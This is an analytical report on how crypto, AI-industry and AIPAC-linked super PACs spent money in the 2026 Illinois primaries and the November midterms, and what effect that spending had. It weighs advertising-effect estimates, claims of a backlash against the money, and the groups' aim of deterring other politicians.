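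Primary voters can't choose by party label, so they should be easier to persuade. Kalla and Broockman found seven estimates from primaries, with an average effect of 4.5 percentage points. They describe the effect as clear, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −1.4 to 10.4, which includes zero. The individual estimates range from 0.4 points for automated phone calls to 42 points for a candidate knocking on doors, with an interval of 5 to 80 for the door-knocking estimate. The two most precise estimates are 0.4 points for the phone calls and 1.4 points for a mail experiment.

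Personal contact by a skilled organization can have a much larger effect. According to an article reposted by Clyburn for Congress, door-to-door canvassing six weeks before Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary raised support for Jim Kenney by 11 points, and most of the effect lasted until the end of the campaign. But Fairshake mainly bought television ads and Think Big bought online ads, and none of the seven primary estimates covers either type of advertising.

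The best evidence on television comes from the borders of media markets. Two neighboring counties in the same state may have similar voters but get their television from different cities, and so see different numbers of ads. Comparing such pairs in general elections from 2000 to 2018 gives the following effects for a candidate with 100 more airings than the opponent:

- about 0.02 percentage points in a presidential race
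- 0.04 in a Senate race
- 0.08 to 0.09 in a House race

Ads matter more in races for lower offices because voters know less about the candidates. In the Senate races, ads cost roughly $200 per vote gained. The same data contain little evidence that ads change which party's voters turn out, so ads seem to work mostly by changing voters' minds.

### What those effects would mean in Illinois

At $200 a vote, Fairshake's $10.1 million against Stratton would have moved about 50,000 votes, or 4 percent of those cast. The $12 million from the governor's Illinois Future PAC would have moved about 60,000 the other way. Stratton won by 96,539 votes. If every voter who changed sides moved between her and Krishnamoorthi, each one changed her lead by two votes. Fairshake would then have cut her lead by about 100,000, and she would have lost narrowly without Illinois Future PAC's spending. If many of those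 voters moved to or from Kelly or the minor candidates instead, both effects would be smaller.

This estimate is rough because the price per vote comes from general elections with two main candidates, in years when airtime was often cheaper. It clearly fails in the 7th District, where $2.48 million would have moved more than 12,000 votes, half as many as Ford received in total. His share hardly changed between January and March, so a loss on that scale is hard to believe. One reason the estimate fails there is that Chicago television reaches the whole metropolitan area, so most of the people who saw an ad about Ford couldn't vote in his district.

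The industry's victories are better judged by comparing the likely effect of the spending with the winner's margin. Peters lost by 28 points and Budzinski won by 52, so no plausible advertising effect decided either race. Bean's five-point win is the industry's only congressional victory that money might have decided. If all the outside support for her moved 4.5 percent of voters from Junaid Ahmed to her, it added nine points to her lead, and she would have lost without it. But the tech groups provided only about a quarter of that support, which would account for a little over two points of her lead, and she would have won without those. On these figures, the AI and crypto money mattered only in combination with AIPAC's.

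Meta's one victory was even less close, since Kendrick won by almost 24 points.

### AIPAC's record in four districts

AIPAC-linked committees had better results by dollars than crypto did, and their record shows more about what kind of spending works. IPM Newsroom's figures cover all four open House districts around Chicago:

| District | AIPAC-linked spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd | $4.4 million for Donna Miller | Won |
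| 7th | About $5 million for Melissa Conyears-Ervin; $60,000 against Jason Friedman | Both lost |
| 8th | $3.9 million for Melissa Bean | Won |
| 9th | $5.8 million for Laura Fine and against Daniel Biss; over $500,000 more for Fine; $266,000 against Kat Abughazaleh | Biss won, Abughazaleh came second and Fine third |

About $8.6 million of this $19.9 million, or 43 percent, got the result AIPAC's allies wanted. That percentage is almost the same as Think Big's and more than four times crypto's. The American Prospect's total of more than $21 million probably includes further spending on attacks against Ahmed and Abughazaleh.

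AIPAC's allies could also measure their results in a more flattering way. According to reports the day before the vote, they now mainly wanted to stop six candidates: Peters, Kina Collins, Ahmed, Yasmeen Bankole, Abughazaleh and Bushra Amiwala. All six lost. Usamah Andrabi of Justice Democrats accused AIPAC of "shifting the goal posts", and a goal made public on the eve of an election is easier to meet. Still, Abughazaleh lost by only about four points, so the list was not limited to candidates who were bound to lose.

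The biggest difference is that AIPAC's allies spent mostly on supporting candidates, while the crypto committees put 93 percent of their money into attacks. Unlike an ad for Miller, an attack on Biss could help any of his 14 opponents. According to the Washington Examiner, the attacks on Biss let Abughazaleh, whom AIPAC's allies opposed even more than him, gain momentum late in the race. The allies then stopped attacking Biss and turned to Amiwala.

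The Examiner puts the cost of the attacks on Biss at nearly $4 million. That may be too high, since WBEZ had counted a little over $2.6 million against Biss and Abughazaleh together by 12 March. AIPAC's super PAC had just spent over $2 million on similar attacks in a New Jersey special election, against Tom Malinowski, a former congressman who was open to conditions on aid to Israel. Analilia Mejia, a progressive further from AIPAC's position, won that primary, and the ads may well have moved votes to her.

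### Did industry money become a liability?

The 9th District also has the best evidence that outside money can hurt the candidate it supports. After The American Prospect and Drop Site News reported that hidden AIPAC-linked committees were helping Fine, her favorability rating fell by 23 points in just over two weeks. Weigel told Illinois Public Media that Biss's campaign had found AIPAC's support for Fine "terribly unpopular". It is unclear how much of the drop the money caused, because Biss was also running against her at the time, but the drop is very large for two weeks.

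This was possible because Democratic voters already had a strong opinion of Israel and Biss had the means to tell them who was behind Fine's ads. In an NBC poll that Weigel cited, 57 percent of Democratic voters viewed Israel negatively and 13 percent positively. Miller and Bean won with similar backing, so AIPAC money was not a liability everywhere.

Crypto and AI money doesn't clearly meet the first condition. The political scientist Brian Gaines thought the public had not yet formed an opinion of either industry, and Stratton's "MAGA-backed" label relied on voters' dislike of Trump instead.

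Fairshake's attacks weren't making Stratton noticeably less popular, and her poll numbers are consistent with a backlash. *Stratton Remains Ahead of Krishnamoorthi in Democratic Primary for U.S. Senate* (Williams, 2026), a Public Policy Polling memo of 10 March, reported that 46 percent of primary voters viewed her favorably, up from 40 percent in an earlier poll. The share who viewed her unfavorably stayed at 16 percent, although Fairshake was spending millions of dollars to raise it.

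But the memo comes from the website of the Democratic Lieutenant Governors Association, which was supporting Stratton, and it overstates her progress. It reports a nine-point swing to her in two weeks, with Krishnamoorthi falling from 34 percent to 30. The firm's previous memo, *Stratton Pulls Ahead of Krishnamoorthi in Democratic Primary for U.S. Senate* (Williams, 2026), shows him at 29 percent in late February; the 34 percent is from the start of that month. With the correct figure, the swing was four points, within the poll's margin of error.

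Pritzker's advertising could also explain Stratton's better ratings. The best story about attacks backfiring is weak evidence about Fairshake, because the radio caller who grew suspicious of the mailers about Stratton and ICE said they came from Progressive Values Illinois. White wrote in her newsletter that crypto money "may be starting to backfire", but that it was unclear whether Illinois was the beginning of a trend or a misstep against two strong candidates.

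The House results make a general backlash unlikely. Bean won with support from both tech networks, and Ford's lead shrank while Fairshake was attacking him. A good test would be to show the same ad to two random groups of voters, tell only one group who paid for it, and compare their views of the candidates. Without such a test, the main evidence for a crypto backlash is two winners who had other advantages.

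### Was the real purpose to deter other politicians?

Fairshake's side makes a version of this argument. A person familiar with its strategy told CoinDesk (2026) that the group doesn't expect to win everything, but will make the point that opposing crypto is expensive. Vetter said something similar publicly: "If you oppose crypto and American innovation, we will show up big." He added that the message was now clear at the state and federal level, which sounds like a warning to state legislators as well as members of Congress.

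Fairshake could afford to repeat such a threat many times. White estimates that the Illinois spending used less than 6 percent of what the crypto super PACs had available. Stratton had the support of a billionaire governor's PAC, and very few politicians have that kind of backing. Even after seeing her win, a senator in another state might reasonably decide that a vote against the industry isn't worth the trouble. Ford is the counterexample, since he survived with less than $500,000 of his own and a retiring congressman's endorsement.

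There is some evidence of changed behavior. CoinDesk reported that some candidates whom Fairshake had opposed later supported crypto initiatives. Axios noted that since the 2024 elections Congress had passed a major stablecoin bill, and the industry had gained friendly regulators at the Securities and Exchange Commission and elsewhere. But President Trump also wanted those things, and politicians may change their minds about crypto for reasons unrelated to Fairshake. Nobody has shown that the Illinois spending changed a particular vote, partly because deterrence is hard to detect when a legislator who quietly drops a bill has no reason to explain why.

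If the threat works, members of Congress who face a competitive primary should move toward the industry's position more than members of the same party who don't. Comparing the two groups could help test this, but the comparison would have to start before the spending, because Fairshake tends to support people who already agree with it.

Stratton's case also gives other candidates little guidance on how to avoid being attacked, which makes it less effective as a threat. She had cast no votes on crypto that she could have changed. Stand With Crypto, which Coinbase backs, gave her an F, but White found that the grade rested on a single statement of 3 March, in which she complained about the money that "MAGA-backed crypto bros" were spending against her. Fairshake had started attacking her before she made that statement.

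## The same groups from Illinois to the November 2026 election

The Associated Press called Illinois an "early setback" for technology firms, but crypto committees won most of the other competitive primaries they spent money on. They lost heavily in November, when Democrats won Congress after the committees had put most of their money behind Republicans. The two AI networks fought their largest contest in New York in June, and neither got the result it wanted. Juliana Stratton and La Shawn Ford, whom Fairshake had tried to stop in Illinois, both won their seats.

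### What Fairshake had left

Just after the Illinois vote, White estimated that crypto had used less than 6 percent of its available funds there. The percentage depends on which total one uses. News reports that spring gave totals of about $193 million or $221 million. Both were right, but the lower figure counts only Fairshake's money. DL News reported a similar amount, $191 million in cash at the end of January.

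The higher figure covers every crypto super PAC, as White explained in *Crypto super PACs have hundreds of millions ready to spend* (2026). Much of the $28 million difference probably belonged to the Digital Freedom Fund, a committee that backs pro-Trump candidates. Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss, who run the crypto exchange Gemini, had given it more than $21 million. They had supported Fairshake in 2024 but gave it nothing for 2026.

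The $14.2 million in crypto spending in Illinois is 6.4 percent of $221 million, so White's estimate is right only if the total is at least $237 million. Another new group, Fellowship PAC, said it had $100 million in commitments, which would more than cover the difference, but its January filing showed no donations and no cash. Whichever total is used, Fairshake could have paid for about a dozen more campaigns the size of the one in Illinois.

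The network did so mostly with money it already had. Citation Needed lists no gift from Coinbase, Ripple or Andreessen Horowitz's founders dated after December 2025. By early December 2026 the network had spent $154.5 million. The tracker shows $67.4 million in remaining cash, but that figure probably predates some of the final ads. The network had $64 million left from 2024 and raised $147.1 million after that, so subtracting its spending leaves less than $57 million.

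### Crypto's better primaries

Crypto groups did well in primaries outside Illinois. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, counted $48.5 million of crypto spending in competitive primaries and runoffs, of which $30.8 million backed winners. Of the $17.7 million on the losing side, $12.8 million (72 percent) went to the campaigns against Stratton and Ford. The next loss White names was the $2.1 million spent against Oliver Gilbert, a Democrat in Florida's 24th District.

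Crypto groups had supported all the winners she names: Barry Moore and Andy Barr, Republicans running for the Senate in Alabama and Kentucky, and three House Democrats, Christian Menefee in Texas, Adrian Boafo in Maryland and Jasmine Clark in Georgia. The three losses she names all came from attacks on candidates. These are examples she chose, not a full list, and Robert Peters did lose in Illinois after being attacked. But the pattern fits the better results that AIPAC's allies got in Illinois.

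Including the AI groups gives a similar result. *Election results*, a page on White's tracker, covers 88 seats where crypto and AI super PACs had spent $133.8 million in the primaries. On election night it showed 72 percent of that money on the winning side, compared with about 16 percent in Illinois. Illinois was therefore an unusually bad state for these groups, but the 72 percent is weak evidence of what the ads achieved, because many of the winners were safe incumbents.

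### The fight over Alex Bores

Jobs and Democracy PAC had canceled a $1 million campaign in Illinois's 2nd District within two days. In New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, it spent $13.2 million supporting Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act. Think Big spent $8.16 million against him, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026).

Those two sums match the $21.3 million that Sledge gives for both networks. In *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, Rogelberg (2026) also counted other groups favoring AI safety, which brought the total support for Bores to $19 million.

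Bores lost the primary on 23 June to Micah Lasher, who won 39 percent of the vote. No AI group had spent heavily to elect Lasher, although the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had contributed $10 million to support him. In his victory speech, Lasher addressed "the two big AI companies" and said, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you". He then promised to pursue the same AI regulation as Bores.

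Leading the Future could point out that Bores, a legislator it had targeted, had lost. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. Here the signal was that anyone who leads a push for AI rules without the industry's input will become a target. Lasher held similar views, but Bores was the one who had faced $8 million of attacks, so a legislator in another state might still take the warning seriously.

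Public First, by contrast, could claim to have shown that a politician who writes AI rules can now expect substantial spending in his defense. One critic of Leading the Future told Axios that the backlash against the attacks had lifted Bores to within a few thousand votes of a seat in Congress (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026).

That claim is hard to check because Bores had at least $13 million of favorable advertising as well as the publicity from being attacked, and either could have raised his support. Lasher had also been expected to win, so it is equally hard to credit Leading the Future with the result. Asked about the loss, Josh Vlasto, speaking for the network, said only that it would keep backing candidates who supported a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails".

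Neither network achieved its larger aim. Leading the Future spent $8 million, but the nominee still wanted to regulate AI. In Kovacevich's view, Public First wanted to claim that it had elected a champion of AI regulation, but it couldn't.

### Why the AI networks spent less in the autumn

The two AI networks spent $50.7 million in primaries, according to Sledge's analysis of FEC records. As of late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending for the whole cycle had gone to contested general election races.

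Bores accounted for 42 percent of the primary spending, so including him makes the drop look steeper. Spending still fell without him. The networks put $29.4 million into other primaries. In the general election, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats, according to a WIRED report cited in *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026).

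Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors campaign money, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people despised data center construction and the spread of AI systems nobody had asked for. Polls support his claim that people dislike both. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, cited a September CNN poll in which more than 75 percent of respondents had fears or concerns about the growth of AI. Seven in ten Americans opposed building data centers locally. Stan reported that voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election day.

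People who dislike AI do not necessarily vote on that basis. Blue Rose Research surveyed more than 6,000 people and found that AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th of 39. Rogelberg reported that result in June, and AI may have become more important to voters since then. An unpopular industry can also run ads about other subjects, as the AI and crypto groups did in Illinois.

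Safe seats also appeal to these groups in their own right, as Fairshake's support for Nikki Budzinski had shown. Think Big later followed the same pattern, spending about $1.1 million to support Representative Ritchie Torres of New York, $638,280 for Robert Menendez and $289,695 for Yvette Clarke. A group that wants both parties to pass a federal AI law has another reason to avoid close general elections, since helping one party's candidate there can anger the other party's leaders. Nobody at the network has given that reason, but it would apply even if AI were popular.

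A shortage of money is the least convincing explanation. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million, according to Stan. Citation Needed lists no cash remaining, but it also lists $80.8 million raised and $37.6 million spent on candidates, so the zero probably means the figure is missing.

Public dislike probably made the networks more cautious, since the change came soon after New York. But in mid-October Leading the Future began running ads through Building the Future, a new committee created to support candidates who favored data centers. That month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

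### The November losses

The three networks active around the Illinois primaries ended the cycle with very different totals. The figures below come from Citation Needed's tracker. The figures for Fairshake and Leading the Future date from early December. Those for Public First date from 22 October, so they omit its last ads.

| Network | Spent on candidates | Races | Illinois share | Largest contest | Result sought? |
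|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairshake | $154.5 million | 89 | 9% | Ohio Senate, $56.6 million | No |
| Leading the Future | $37.6 million | 50 | 7% | Against Bores, $8.2 million | Yes |
| Public First | $23.3 million | 14 | 0% | For Bores, $13.2 million | No |

In Ohio, Fairshake supported Jon Husted, a Republican, who lost to Sherrod Brown, the former senator Fairshake claimed to have removed in 2024. Fairshake and other crypto committees spent $64 million on the race, the most the industry had ever spent on one. Fairshake also supported two House Republicans who lost, Bryan Steil of Wisconsin, who chaired a subcommittee on digital assets, and Bill Huizenga of Michigan. Its only success in a competitive general election was in Nebraska, where it spent $13.5 million against Dan Osborn, an independent who lost to Senator Pete Ricketts.

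Fairshake's spokesman nevertheless told a crypto newsletter that the network had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. White, whose overall count is similar, found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its money, roughly $77 million, went to the losing side, and about nine-tenths of that was spent in Ohio and on the two failed Illinois attacks.

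Leading the Future's biggest general election loss was in South Carolina, where Democrat Annie Andrews beat Darline Graham for a Senate seat. Andrews had called Graham "Data Center Darline". The network spent $5.2 million supporting Graham, part of it in her primary runoff. Reports from the days after the vote put the total at $4.1 million or $4.8 million, probably because some filings came in later. Graham was the only candidate who received more support from Leading the Future than Jesse Jackson Jr., and both lost. In North Carolina, the network had spent $509,000 to help Laurie Buckhout win a Republican primary, but she lost the general election to Representative Don Davis.

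Public First called the night "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", but its own results were mixed. It spent about $600,000 against Representative Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, who lost to Manny Rutinel. But Rhett Marques, whom it had supported with $960,000 in an Alabama primary, lost in November in a district redrawn to favor his party. In Fortune's tally of the closest races, which Stan cites, most Republicans backed by either AI network lost.

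### Was it a backlash?

The morning after the November vote, White (2026) reported in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that the industries' side had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by then. She later argued that the November results showed more clearly than the Illinois primaries whether voters were turning against technology money or the groups had simply picked strong opponents.

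The November election is a poor test of that. All nine losing candidates were Republicans, in an election that gave Democrats control of Congress. Of the 12 races, 11 had a Democrat as one of the two main candidates, and the Democrat won all 11. Someone could have predicted those results from the candidates' parties, without knowing who had received crypto or AI money.

The list also includes groups that had no part in Illinois. In five of the nine losses, in Michigan, Iowa, Texas, Maine and Kansas, the spenders White names were other committees, such as the Digital Freedom Fund and the conservative AI group Alliance for a Better Future. Those five Senate races show that technology money in general did badly that night, but they can't be counted as losses for Fairshake or Leading the Future.

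The networks chose to favor Republicans. Fairshake spent $74.8 million supporting Republicans and $30.5 million supporting Democrats, and nearly two-thirds of Leading the Future's support also went to Republicans. Anger about AI may have contributed to the Democratic wins. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits opposition to data centers with shaping key races. If so, that opposition could have hurt Republicans whether or not an AI super PAC had helped them. Counting wins and losses can't show a backlash against the money itself, which would require evidence that Republicans who received it did worse than similar Republicans who didn't. Party differences don't complicate the Illinois primaries, since all the candidates were Democrats.

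White has a stronger point about Fairshake's reputation. In 2024 Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said that being anti-crypto was "a good way to end your career", and Brown was the obvious example. Brown is now going back to the Senate after the industry spent more against him than it had on any race before. That weakens the threat, at least for politicians who can raise a lot of money themselves.

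### The Illinois nominees in November

Stratton easily beat the Republican Don Tracy, as Dougherty and Malevska reported in *Stratton coasts to victory to become Illinois' newest U.S. senator* (2026). She will be the second Black woman to represent Illinois in the Senate, according to PBS News' *Juliana Stratton makes history with Black women in the Senate* (2026). Ford won the 7th District, which Mordacq described in *La Shawn Ford wins 7th district in a landslide* (2026) as the first change of congressman for much of the West Side in nearly 30 years.

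South Side Weekly's *Illinois Midterm Election 2026* (2026) also reported wins by Donna Miller, against the Republican Mike Noack in the 2nd District, and Daniel Biss in the 9th. White's count implies that Melissa Bean won the 8th, because no favorite backed by Fairshake lost and the three defeats in competitive general elections were Husted, Huizenga and Steil. WTTW News' *US House Winners From Illinois on Midterms, Legacy and Making Change* (2026) reported that the state was sending five new members to the House.

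The technology groups seem to have stayed out of these contests after March. Fairshake's total spending against Stratton and Think Big's total spending for Bean had hardly changed by December. All five seats were safely Democratic, so outside groups could do little to affect the results.

The newcomers take office in January 2027, so none of them has yet voted in Congress on AI or crypto.
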